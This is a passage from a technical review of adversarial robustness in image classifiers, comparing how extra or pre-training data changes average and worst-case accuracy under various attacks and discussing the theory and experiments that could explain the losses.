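| Hexagons, 6-7-2 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| Noise background | 27.5 | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 51.6 | 41.6 | 45.5 |
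| Mean of the six categories | 27.1 | 24.0 | 24.3 |

Going from MetaCLIP-400M to DFN-2B lowers the mean success rate from 27.1% to 24.0%, but raises the strongest attack's success rate from 83.0% to 87.7%. Of the 24 attacks, 20 become less successful and four more successful. The largest increase is 10 points, for the dense hexagon mask. This is the same pattern as on CIFAR-10, but with different attacks and a much larger network.

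Averaging by category hides most of the increase in attack strength. Three polygon masks get stronger, but four others in the same category get weaker, so the category average rises only from 37.2% to 37.9%. The circle masks weaken on average, from 53.3% to 50.4%, although the most opaque one becomes more effective.

Those circle masks are also a real example of accuracy curves that cross. DFN-2B is 8 points better than MetaCLIP-400M at an opacity of 50, about equal at 110 and 5 points worse at 140. Someone who tested circles only at opacities of 50 and 80 would conclude that DFN-2B was clearly more robust. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that even a slight increase in strength can remove a model's advantage.

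DFN-2B's higher clean accuracy, 78.9% against 72.3% for MetaCLIP-400M, partly offsets its losses. The formula above gives robust accuracies of 12.3% for MetaCLIP-400M and 9.7% for DFN-2B on the strongest circle mask, and 22.4% and 16.6% on the dense hexagon mask, so both losses remain. On the other two masks that became more successful, the models' robust accuracies are within half a point of each other. Those two masks are more likely to change a correct answer from DFN-2B, but the share of masked images classified correctly is no lower than for MetaCLIP-400M.

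With the full MetaCLIP set, by contrast, both the average and the worst case improve over MetaCLIP-400M. The mean attack success rate falls to 24.3%, and the strongest attack's success rate falls to 77.3%. However, two hexagon masks become more successful, by 2.5 and 3.7 points, and robust accuracy falls slightly on both. As on CIFAR-10, neither summary score reflects these losses.

### What else differs between these models

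The MetaCLIP pair is the better test of quantity, because the same selection method produced both sets. DFN-2B has five times as many images as MetaCLIP-400M, but its quality filter also chose different images, which could explain the losses. According to the list of models, MetaCLIP-400M also uses QuickGELU, a slightly different activation function, and the other two models don't.

Each training set also has only one model. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so test noise is too small to explain a change of 10 points. But two training runs on identical data might differ by more than test noise, and measuring that difference would require more than one model per training set. This uncertainty matters most for the smaller losses on the full MetaCLIP set.

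None of the CLIP models had adversarial training, so all 24 attacks are unseen, unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which had a training attack. The comparison supports the general point that more data can help on average but hurt on particular image changes. It is weak evidence about how extra data affects adversarial training.

It is also unclear whether the strongest attack is fair. Six people classified pictures under the dense hexagon mask at an opacity of 128 and were right 93% of the time, so that mask leaves the object recognisable. But they each chose from only ten easily distinguished classes, and the test did not include the circle mask, which sets the worst case for these models.

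### Other training sets and networks

Zimmerli and colleagues' full results include three more CLIP models of this size. The figures below average the categories in the same way. For all six models, the strongest attack is the most opaque circle mask.

| Training set | Image-caption pairs | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean success rate (%) | Strongest attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 400 million | 70.8 | 26.5 | 78.2 |
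| MetaCLIP-400M | 400 million | 72.3 | 27.1 | 83.0 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 76.9 | 23.1 | 80.9 |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 78.9 | 24.0 | 87.7 |
| LAION-2B and COYO-700M | 2 billion | 77.4 | 18.5 | 69.8 |
| MetaCLIP full | 2.5 billion | 74.2 | 24.3 | 77.3 |

The two smallest datasets have the two worst means, so more data goes with a better average. The values in the last column don't follow dataset size. Whether extra data seems to help or hinder the strongest attack depends on the baseline. DataComp-1B improves both scores compared with MetaCLIP-400M. Compared with OpenAI's dataset, which is the same size as MetaCLIP-400M, it improves the mean but makes the strongest attack 2.7 points more successful.

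Two of the datasets have 2 billion pairs each, but the models trained on them score 18 points apart under the strongest attack. The better model, EVA02, was trained on pairs from two sources. Zimmerli and colleagues credit that mixture, but EVA02 also uses a modified version of the architecture, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone.

ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP network, was trained on two datasets from the same source, LAION-400M and LAION-2B, which is about five times larger. With the larger dataset, the mean attack success rate falls from 41.9% to 40.2% and the highest single rate from 96.2% to 95.1%. However, five of the 24 attacks, all four circle masks and the dense hexagon mask, become more successful by 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points. The changes are small, and the two models again differ in activation function. Still, this is another case in which a larger dataset improves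 both summary scores while making some attacks more successful.

The last pair, two BEiTv2 networks, uses labelled images. Both had the same self-supervised pre-training on ImageNet-1K. One then trained on the ImageNet-1K labels alone, while the other trained first on the labels of ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images instead of 1.2 million. With the extra labelled data, the mean attack success rate fell from 25.4% to 20.1%, and the strongest attack's rate fell from 77.9% to 69.0%. Four attacks became slightly more successful, by at most 2.8 points.

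Even here, the mean poorly represents a typical change. The success rate on one noisy background dropped from 61.1% to 23.9%, which accounts for about 2 of the 5.3 points. The sparse hexagon mask, 6-4-2, was initially the strongest attack, but its success rate fell from 77.9% to 49.9%. The dense mask, whose rate hardly changed, then became the strongest.

### Pre-training before adversarial training

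Extra data can also be used before adversarial training, to pre-train the network. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, researchers adapted 40 pre-trained networks to six small datasets, each with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images. They trained with ℓ∞ attacks of strength 4/255 and tested on unaltered images, on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow.

Most of the 40 networks differ in several ways at once, but for four architectures there is a version pre-trained on ImageNet-1K and another pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, the larger set of about 14 million images. The study's total score adds up 30 accuracies, one for each combination of dataset and test. Dividing by 30 gives the average accuracy in percent:

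| Network | Training loss | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-22k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | TRADES | 54.7 | 66.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Adversarial training | 48.0 | 53.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | TRADES | 52.0 | 50.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Adversarial training | 47.3 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B | TRADES | 41.7 | 30.7 |
| ViT-B | Adversarial training | 37.7 | 29.1 |
| ViT-S | TRADES | 30.5 | 27.5 |
| ViT-S | Adversarial training | 9.1 | 21.6 |

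The larger pre-training set raises the average in three of the eight comparisons and lowers it in five, so this kind of extra data does not reliably improve even the average. The study's general advice, that convolutional networks pre-trained on large labelled datasets often do best, holds for the large ConvNeXt-B but not for its smaller version.

Part of the scatter probably comes from tuning. Each configuration had 140 minutes of computation for finding good training settings, which may not have been enough for all of them. An average of 9.1% looks more like the result of a failed run than an effect of the data.

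Adding a training step between pre-training and adversarial training also matters. A third version of ConvNeXt-B was trained on ImageNet-22k and then on ImageNet-1K before the adversarial stage. With TRADES, it averaged 56.7%, only 2 points above the version that was never trained on ImageNet-22k. The extra step removed most of the 11-point advantage of pre-training on ImageNet-22k alone, even though it didn't reduce the amount of training data.

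Another pair of models isolates the effect of the pre-training data better. Both are ConvNeXt-B networks with CLIP pre-training on LAION images, and their names indicate that both processed 13 billion samples. One drew its samples from LAION-2B and the other from a subset chosen for aesthetic quality. After training with TRADES, the network pre-trained on the larger, less selective set averaged 64.7%, and the other averaged 60.8%.

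The ranking tables combine all five tests, so any of these averages could hide a drop in accuracy on one attack. The separate accuracies are in the project's online repository. Across the 80 combinations of network and loss function, the rank correlation between two tests averages about 0.8 in absolute value. A network that does well on one test usually does well on the others, which makes a large hidden drop less likely. Clean accuracy was the worst predictor of accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. None of the adversarial tests involved warping or recolouring, the attacks that caused problems on CIFAR-10.

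### Adversarial training on ImageNet

The largest adversarially trained models in these studies come from AdvXL, a method that makes it practical to train giant networks on web-scale data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network on DataComp-1B, a set of 1.4 billion images also used for CLIP models above. On ImageNet-1K, the network beat the previous records for robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.4 points for ℓ∞ attacks, 14.2 for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1.

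Wang and colleagues' released version has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and robust accuracies of 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7% on the three attacks. Subtracting the margins gives earlier records of about 59.6%, 56.2% and 33.8%. The lowest of the three robust accuracies therefore improved by as much as the average did, unlike on CIFAR-10.

This is encouraging for pixel attacks but doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data. The network is also far larger than earlier ones, and judging by Zimmerli and colleagues' second fit, size could account for much of the gain. The earlier records may also belong to different models, in which case no single model improved by these amounts. Good results on three pixel attacks are also weak evidence about robustness to StAdv or ReColor.

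Generated images have helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts to use them on ImageNet brought only limited improvements. In their own experiments, the training loss began to oscillate and the network overfitted to the attack, so they had to change the training procedure to get the benefit. Datasets with larger images and more classes may therefore not show as large a gain as CIFAR-10.

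*OODRobustBench*, whose six unseen attacks gave the closest check on the CIFAR-10 experiment, also covers ImageNet. In 23 of its tests, the attack stays the same but the photographs change, for example because they come from a different source. Across the models it covers, robustness on these photographs rises almost linearly with robustness on the usual test images, so extra data that improves the standard score should usually help on new photographs too. The trend is much less reliable when the attack changes, as the weak link between ℓ∞ and StAdv accuracy showed.

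### Average and worst-attack changes across studies

The table below gives the comparisons in percentage points, rounded to whole numbers. "Better" means a lower attack success rate or a higher accuracy, depending on the study. The last column compares the most damaging attack before with the most damaging one after, which may be a different attack.

| Study and model | What varied | Average | Worst attack |
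|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerli and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP-400M to DFN-2B: 5 times the data, different filtering | Better by 3 | Worse by 5 |
| Zimmerli and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's set to DataComp-1B: 3.5 times the data, different selection | Better by 3 | Worse by 3 |
| Zimmerli and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP-400M to the full set: 6 times the data | Better by 3 | Better by 6, but two other attacks worse |
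| Zimmerli and colleagues, CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M to LAION-2B: 5 times the data | Better by 2 | Better by 1, but five other attacks worse |
| Zimmerli and colleagues, BEiTv2 | 1.2 million to 14 million labelled images | Better by 5 | Better by 9, but four other attacks worse |
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, TRADES | Pre-training on 1.2 million or 14 million images | Better by 11 for ConvNeXt-B, worse by 2 to 11 for three other networks | Not separated from the average |
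| Wang and colleagues, AdvXL | Network size and data together | Better by 13 | Better by 13, over three pixel attacks |
| *OODRobustBench* | Extra real or generated images in adversarial training | Better, by an amount shown only in a chart | Not separated from the average |

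## Finding out why an attack got worse

Extra data can make a network better at resisting the attack it was trained against and worse at resisting another, as with the StAdv and ReColor losses on CIFAR-10. The cause could be a closer fit to the training attack, flaws in the extra images, or a difference in how long or how well the network trained. No study found so far establishes the cause. Dai and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 losses but did not test explanations for them.

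A simple identity narrows down what needs explaining. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, split the loss on an unseen attack into parts. Write $\hat L_S$ for the average loss on the training images under the training attack S, $L_S$ for the expected loss on new images under the same attack, and $L_T$ for the expected loss on new images under an unseen attack T. Then

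$$L_T=\hat L_S+(L_S-\hat L_S)+(L_T-L_S)$$

The first bracket is the gap between training images and new images, which more data should shrink. The second is the gap between the two attacks, which more data affects only indirectly. If LPIPS accuracy rises by 4 points and StAdv accuracy falls by 6, the gap between the attacks has widened by 10 points. Any explanation has to account for why robustness to the training attack carries over less well with the extra images.

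The same paper proves that the second bracket is at most a constant times the feature variation, which is how far apart the unseen attack can push a network's internal features for two versions of the same image. This suggests measuring feature variation first, which takes little compute. If it is higher under StAdv with extra data, the features have probably become more sensitive to warping. If it is unchanged, the final layer, which turns features into a class, is a more likely cause. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, higher feature variation allows a larger loss but does not prove that it caused one.

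### Ruling out a faulty attack

Sometimes the cause is the attack, and the network has not changed. For example, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network on MNIST against ℓ∞ attacks. It resisted gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but failed against attacks that don't use gradients.

The network's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are zero, so a slight change to one of them has no effect on the loss. The gradient therefore gives the attacker no direction to follow, even though a larger change would cross the threshold and could fool the network, a problem called gradient masking.

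If the network trained without extra data masks its gradients against StAdv and the one trained with extra data does not, extra data would appear to lower accuracy under StAdv even though the two networks are equally robust. Running the attack for more steps may not help, because the gradient can stay at zero. It is better to test whether StAdv images that fool one network also fool the other, or to use an attack that doesn't need gradients. The CIFAR-10 experiment shows no sign of gradient masking, but these checks can be run without any new training.

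### A closer fit to the training attack

Extra data may lead a network to rely more on features that survive the training attack and less on others. If a different attack targets the favoured features, accuracy under that attack will fall.

An invented example with two features shows how this could raise the average. Each feature has mean 2 for one class and −2 for the other, plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Eight attacks each remove the signal from the second feature and leave only its noise. A ninth attack does this to the first feature. Accuracy on the eight attacks is then

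$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2w_1}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For the ninth attack, $w_2$ replaces $w_1$ in the numerator.

| Weights | No attack (%) | Each of the eight attacks (%) | Ninth attack (%) | Average over nine attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 99.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| 2:1 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

Moving the weights from 1:1 to 2:1 raises average accuracy by 2.5 points and lowers accuracy on the ninth attack by 10.7 points. If the training attack is one of the eight, the best weights for resisting it are 1:0. Accuracy on the ninth attack would then be 50%, no better than guessing, while average accuracy would be 92.4%, slightly higher than with 1:1 weights.

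The example shows that moving the weights in this direction would improve the average and worsen the minimum. It doesn't explain why extra images would move the weights this way, which is an assumption here.

It also leaves out the benefits of extra images. They raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the change in weights lowers it slightly, so the real networks must also have improved in another way. Suppose extra data also makes both features less noisy. At weights of 2:1, the noise would have to fall from 1 to about 0.63 for accuracy on the ninth attack to return to 92.1%. A smaller reduction in noise would still leave a loss, and a larger one would completely hide the effect of the shift in weights.

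### Trade-offs between attacks

Theory supports the idea that different attacks can require different features. Tramèr and Boneh study a problem with one strong feature and d weak ones, where the label is +1 or −1. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p_0$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is η times the label plus zero-mean noise with standard deviation 1, where η is a constant divided by √d.

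The following accuracies are for 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02 and $p_0$ = 0.95:

| Classifier | No attack (%) | ℓ∞, ε = 0.04 (%) | ℓ1, ε = 2 (%) | Average of the attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 | 49.9 |

The ℓ∞ attack shifts every weak feature by 0.04, which reverses their average signal but is far too little to flip the strong feature. The ℓ1 attack can use its whole budget to flip the strong feature, but the same budget has almost no effect on a sum of 10,000 weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over these two attacks, the same accuracy as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

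They prove almost the same limit for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and translations, which are closer to StAdv. A spatial attacker can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. For shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, the strong feature has 49 possible positions. A classifier can ignore all of them and use the remaining weak features, but then an ℓ∞ attack defeats it.

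The conflict is much milder on real CIFAR-10 images. A network trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy on that attack but about 9% on rotations and translations. A second network, trained on rotations and translations, had about 83% accuracy on those and 0% on the ℓ∞ attack. A single network trained on both averaged 73.0%, about 4 points less than the average of the first two networks on the attacks they were trained on. The tests used only 1,000 images, so each number could easily be off by a point or two.

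The networks trained on both attacks also reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised images because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks. Or there may have been too few images to learn such features, in which case extra data would ease the trade-off. That would fit the joint ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, where extra data raised minimum CR.

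If a network is well below the theoretical limit on both attacks, extra data can improve both. A gain on one attack forces a loss on the other only when the network is close to the limit. Under LPIPS training, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness rose together, even though the strictest theorem is about these two attacks.

A related theorem covers random rotations. In the problem studied by Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?*, the strong feature is at the centre of the image, where rotation doesn't move it, and equals the label with probability p. Rotation rearranges the weak features, which form a pattern. The theorem implies

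$$A_{\ell_\infty}\le 1-\frac{1-p}{p}\,A_{\text{spatial}}$$

where the two A's are accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and under random rotation. If spatial accuracy is 97% and p is 0.6, ℓ∞ accuracy can be at most 35%. If p is 0.9, the limit is 89%. The more reliable the strong feature is, the less the classifier has to sacrifice.

Kamath and colleagues also found a gradual trade-off in real networks on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10. As they trained networks against larger ℓ∞ changes, predictions became less stable under random rotations and translations. Training on larger rotations or translations made the networks less robust to ℓ∞ changes.

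These experiments varied the strength of the training attack, not the number of images. They are evidence about extra data only if adding images affects a network in much the same way as strengthening the attack. Random rotations are also milder than StAdv, which searches for the worst case.

A more specific objection applies to LPIPS training. Dai and colleagues noted in 2022 that the LPIPS attack covers a large portion of the StAdv and ReColor changes used in such tests, so a closer fit to it should help against both. The strongest StAdv and ReColor changes may lie outside the LPIPS limit of 0.5 used in training, but Dai and colleagues don't report these distances. Measuring the LPIPS distance of each successful StAdv image would settle this without retraining. If most lie inside the limit, the network is failing on changes that its training was supposed to cover, and the approximate training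 attack may not be finding them.

### Flaws in the extra images

The extra images might teach the network to rely on the wrong features. For example, a diffusion model could generate cars in a narrower range of colours than real photographs contain, or animals in fewer poses. A network trained mostly on such images could treat colour or shape as more reliable than it is, which would make recolouring or warping attacks more effective.

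This could reproduce the two-feature example even if the classifier fit the training attack no more closely. Suppose the first feature has a standard deviation of 1 in real images but only 0.5 in generated ones. In a batch with 70% generated images, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the feature's variance is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.475. For normally distributed noise, the best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights become about 2.1 to 1. Accuracy on the eight attacks would rise to about 96%, and accuracy on the ninth would fall to about 80%.

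The accuracies alone therefore can't show whether the network fits the attack more closely or has learned from images that vary too little.

Wrong labels are a less likely cause of a large loss. Random label errors weaken both features equally, so they don't change the ratio of the weights. Errors that depend on one feature do change it, but not by much if the labeller is accurate. For example, a labeller that uses only the first feature is 97.7% accurate. A learner that averages the pseudo-labelled inputs would weight the two features about 1.06 to 1, and accuracy on the ninth attack would fall by only 0.6 points.

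The evidence on real images is mixed. In the earlier tests, a moderate share of random label errors or irrelevant images did little damage, but those tests covered only ℓ∞ attacks. Wrong labels could still do more harm under StAdv or ReColor. *OODRobustBench* found that real and generated extra images both improve effective robustness, but real ones improve it more. This also suggests that image quality matters for unseen attacks.

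None of the models had adversarial training in the comparison where DFN-2B improved average robustness but reduced robustness to the strongest attack. The loss therefore can't have come from fitting a training attack, and its cause was possibly the filtering of DFN-2B's images.

On CIFAR-10, the generated images improved clean accuracy and robustness to six attack types, so they are probably not poor in general. If a flaw in the images caused the losses, it would have to affect robustness to warping and recolouring in particular. Nobody appears to have measured whether the DDPM images vary less than real ones in shape or colour.

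### Training length and network size

Models trained with extra data often receive more weight updates, and the extra data can keep later updates useful by preventing robust overfitting. Either effect could change robustness to unseen attacks, regardless of what the new images contain.

Dai and colleagues tested the effect of training length without extra data. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs and tested a saved copy every five. Under LPIPS training, mean CR generally rose over time while minimum CR fell. Longer training, like extra data, can therefore improve the average while making the worst case worse.

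However, the fall came only from elastic attacks. For StAdv and ReColor, the lowest ratio generally peaked at the end of training, so extra updates alone don't explain their losses well. The ratio for the LPIPS attack itself began to fall after about 100 epochs, around when the learning rate first dropped. Dai and colleagues interpret this decline as overfitting to the training images.

They then added elastic attacks at a strength of 0.7 to the LPIPS training, using whichever attack gave the higher loss. The training curves barely changed, which is some evidence against the idea that elastic robustness falls because training neglects elastic attacks. But the test range goes up to a strength of 1, and the lowest ratio is usually at the strongest setting, so training at 0.7 may not have been enough.

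With ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training, minimum CR drops within the first 50 epochs and then hardly changes. With joint training, most of the drop comes in the first ten epochs. An untrained network is essentially guessing, so even the strongest attack leaves it with about 10% accuracy. Once the network starts to use the image, an attacker can push its accuracy below that. The early drop in minimum CR therefore mostly reflects the network starting to learn, and is weak evidence about the effect of extra training later.

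Dai and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, again without extra data. Under LPIPS training, the two smaller networks generally had higher clean accuracy and CR. For StAdv and ReColor, though, the lowest ratio tended to be higher in larger networks. The table compares these results with the effect of extra data under LPIPS training.

| Attack type | Extra data | Longer training | Larger network |
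|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Better | Worse after about 100 epochs | Worse |
| ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and both JPEG attacks | Better | Better | Worse |
| StAdv and ReColor | Worse | Better | Better |
| Elastic | No gain | Worse | Worse |

Extra data and larger networks have opposite effects on every attack type except elastic. In both comparisons, robustness to StAdv and ReColor changes in the opposite direction from clean accuracy and from robustness to the pixel and JPEG attacks. This looks like a trade-off between two groups of attacks, which supports the idea that networks shift their reliance from some features to others. The evidence is indirect, since the results of the two experiments may have different causes.

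Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack types they see in training. If so, larger networks should be more robust to the LPIPS attack after LPIPS training, but smaller networks do better on that attack too. Larger networks might instead overfit to the training images, or need more than 100 epochs to train well. If they overfit to the images, it would make sense for extra data to have the opposite effect, because it reduces such overfitting.

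With ℓ∞ training, by contrast, the largest network had much higher clean accuracy than the smaller ones but a lower mean CR. The relationship between clean accuracy and robustness to the different attacks therefore depends on the attack used in training.

### Theorems in which more data hurts

Two theoretical papers prove that extra training examples can hurt a robust classifier even when every example is real and correctly labelled. Both study error on unperturbed data after training against a single ℓ∞ attack, so they don't directly explain why accuracy improves against one attack and falls against another. But they do show how more data can make a learner discard a useful feature.

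Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compare a robust classifier with an ordinary one trained on the same n examples. In the simplest version of their problem, every feature has mean μ times the label and standard deviation σ. The loss is linear, −y(w·x), and no weight can be larger than W in absolute value. The quantity of interest is the gap

$$g_n=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{\text{clean}}(\text{robust})-L_{\text{clean}}(\text{ordinary})\bigr]$$

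When the attack strength ε is greater than μ, the gap grows with every added example. When ε is smaller than μ, the gap first grows and eventually shrinks. The growth lasts at least while

$$n<\max\left\{\tfrac32,\;2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\right\}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

For μ = 1 and σ = 2, this means n < 6 at ε = 0.5 and n < 24 at ε = 0.95. As ε approaches μ, the growing stage can become arbitrarily long.

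The gap can grow while the robust classifier improves. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.5, going from one training example to four lowers the robust classifier's clean loss from −0.37 to −0.62 per feature. The ordinary classifier's loss falls a little more, from −0.38 to −0.68, so the gap widens. Someone looking only at the gap might conclude that the extra examples did harm.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, therefore study the robust classifier's own clean loss. They describe three regimes:

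| Adversary | Attack strength ε relative to the class mean μ | Clean loss as examples are added |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Well below μ | Always falls |
| Medium | Just below μ | Falls, rises, then falls again |
| Strong | Above μ | Eventually rises |

The proofs for the linear loss in both papers seem to contain an error. If u is the average of label times feature over the training examples, the worst-case loss for one weight w is −wu + ε|w|. When |u| is smaller than ε, this loss is zero at w = 0 and positive everywhere else, so the best weight is zero. The formula in both papers instead gives a weight of the maximum size with the wrong sign. Correcting the error halves the gap found by Chen and colleagues but doesn't change when the gap grows. For Min and colleagues, the strong regime remains, but the medium one disappears under the linear loss, because the corrected clean loss falls with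 every new example whenever ε is below μ.

Their other results don't rely on that formula. In simulations with one normally distributed feature (mean 1, standard deviation 1), classification error fell with more data at ε ≤ 0.5, except over the first few examples. For ε between 0.7 and 1.0, it rose and then fell, and above 1 it kept rising. For a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, the loss was already rising at ε = 0.7, although the mean was again 1.

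Min and colleagues also prove that the error always rises as training data is added in an artificial problem. At each of N places there is one point of each class, on opposite sides of a line. The training attack is strong enough to push a point past the one opposite it. To protect a training point, the classifier has to move its boundary beyond the opposite point, which it then misclassifies. Its default boundary, before any training, classifies every point correctly, so training can only make it worse. An image classifier doesn't classify everything correctly before training, which limits how far the proof applies to CIFAR-10.

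The strong regime of the linear problem is more useful for explaining losses on particular attacks. Take one feature with μ = 1 and σ = 2, and a training attack with ε = 1.2. With the corrected weights, the learner keeps the feature only if its average u is beyond 1.2 in either direction:

| Training examples | Keeps the feature with the correct sign (%) | Keeps it with the wrong sign (%) |
|---|---|---|
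| 1 | 46.0 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 42.1 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With few examples, noise often makes the feature look stronger than it is, and the learner keeps it. With many examples, the average settles near 1, where the training attack can overpower the feature, so the learner drops it. The feature would still have been useful on unperturbed data and against a different attack that leaves it intact.

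This is one possible reason why extra data would shift the weights, as the two-feature example assumes. Clean accuracy could still rise, because a network has many features, and extra data can improve the ones it keeps by enough to outweigh the loss of the ones it drops. But the toy learner judges each feature separately with a simple cut-off, and nobody has shown that adding images makes a deep network drop features this way.

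### Experiments that would separate the causes

Repeating the LPIPS experiment with a few changes would distinguish the explanations better than testing existing models again. The table shows the result we would expect from each cause if it acted alone. The same predictions apply to ReColor.

| Experiment | Closer fit to the training attack | Flawed extra images | More weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
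| Give the networks with and without extra data equally many updates | StAdv loss remains | StAdv loss remains | StAdv loss disappears |
| Train on 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 original images, with equally many updates | StAdv accuracy falls as images are added | No fall | No fall |
| Replace the 50,000 original images with 50,000 generated ones | No special loss on StAdv | Larger loss on StAdv than on other attacks | No special loss on StAdv |
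| Use StAdv as the training attack, with and without extra data | Extra data helps against StAdv | Extra data helps little or hurts | Extra data helps against StAdv |

The easiest first check is to train with equal numbers of updates and equal batch sizes, because the original experiment leaves it unclear whether either was equal. The runs on different numbers of original images are the best test of whether image flaws are responsible. All those images are real and have human labels, so a diffusion model or pseudo-labeller could not have caused a fall in StAdv accuracy.

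Varying the strength of the LPIPS training attack would further test the closer-fit explanation. If the network drops features that the training attack can overpower, a stronger attack should make it drop more of them, and extra data should then reduce StAdv accuracy by more. If flawed images are the cause, extra data should still reduce StAdv accuracy somewhat when the training attack is weak. The StAdv attacks in these tests would have to be mild enough to keep accuracy well above zero.

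Better optimisation is harder to separate from a closer fit, because extra data may make each update more effective even when the number of updates is the same. One way to separate them is to save copies of each network throughout training and plot each copy's StAdv accuracy against its LPIPS accuracy. If the networks with and without extra data follow the same curve, the extra images have only moved the network further along it. If the network with extra data has lower StAdv accuracy at the same LPIPS accuracy, the content of the images probably matters too.

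## Changing the training so that extra data does not cost an attack

When extra data lowers a network's accuracy against one attack, developers can leave out the extra images, which also gives up their benefits, or keep them and change the training. No published experiment appears to show which change would reverse the drops in accuracy against StAdv and ReColor on CIFAR-10. Some evidence supports the main training changes, but most of it comes from networks trained without extra data.

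| Change to the training | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a smaller share of extra images | None for unseen attacks | Probably some of the gain on other attacks |
| Train on the affected attack as well | Good for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, including with extra data | Lower accuracy on the original training attack |
| Penalise unstable outputs | Large gains on StAdv and ReColor, without extra data | Lower clean accuracy or lower accuracy on pixel attacks |
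| Strengthen the training attack | Large gain on StAdv, without extra data | Much lower clean accuracy |
| Fine-tune on the affected attack | A quick method exists for pixel attacks | Possible loss of robustness learned earlier |

### Training on several attacks

Adding the affected attack to the training raises the question of how to combine it with the original one. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two rules. Write $L_{k,i}$ for the loss on image i after attack k has altered it, with n attacks and N images:

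$$\text{averaging: }\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L_{k,i}(\theta),\qquad \text{maximum: }\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}L_{k,i}(\theta)$$

Both rules run every attack on every image. Averaging trains on all the altered copies to improve average robust accuracy. The maximum rule trains only on the copy with the highest loss, to improve union accuracy.

The two rules can push the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose the loss is currently 1.0 under attack A and 2.0 under attack B. Raising one of the network's weights lowers the loss under A at a rate of 3 per unit and raises the loss under B at a rate of 1 per unit. The average slope is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, so averaging raises the weight. The maximum rule considers only B, which has the larger loss, and lowers the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update gives:

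| Rule | Change in weight | Loss under A | Loss under B | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Averaging | +0.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Maximum | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Random draw, A chosen | +0.3 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Random draw, B chosen | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Averaging improves the mean by making the worse attack more effective, so adding an attack to training doesn't guarantee higher accuracy against it.

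The last two rows show stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* introduced to save time. For each batch, SAT picks one attack uniformly at random and trains only on that one. An update therefore takes about as much computation as in ordinary adversarial training, however many attacks are in the set. In the example, the two possible changes average +0.1, the same as under averaging. SAT takes less computation than averaging but is noisier, and it can neglect a difficult attack in the same way.

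Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, object that averaging and the maximum rule run each attack separately, so no attack can build on progress made by another. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks into one:

1. Start with an unaltered image and compute how the loss depends on each pixel value.
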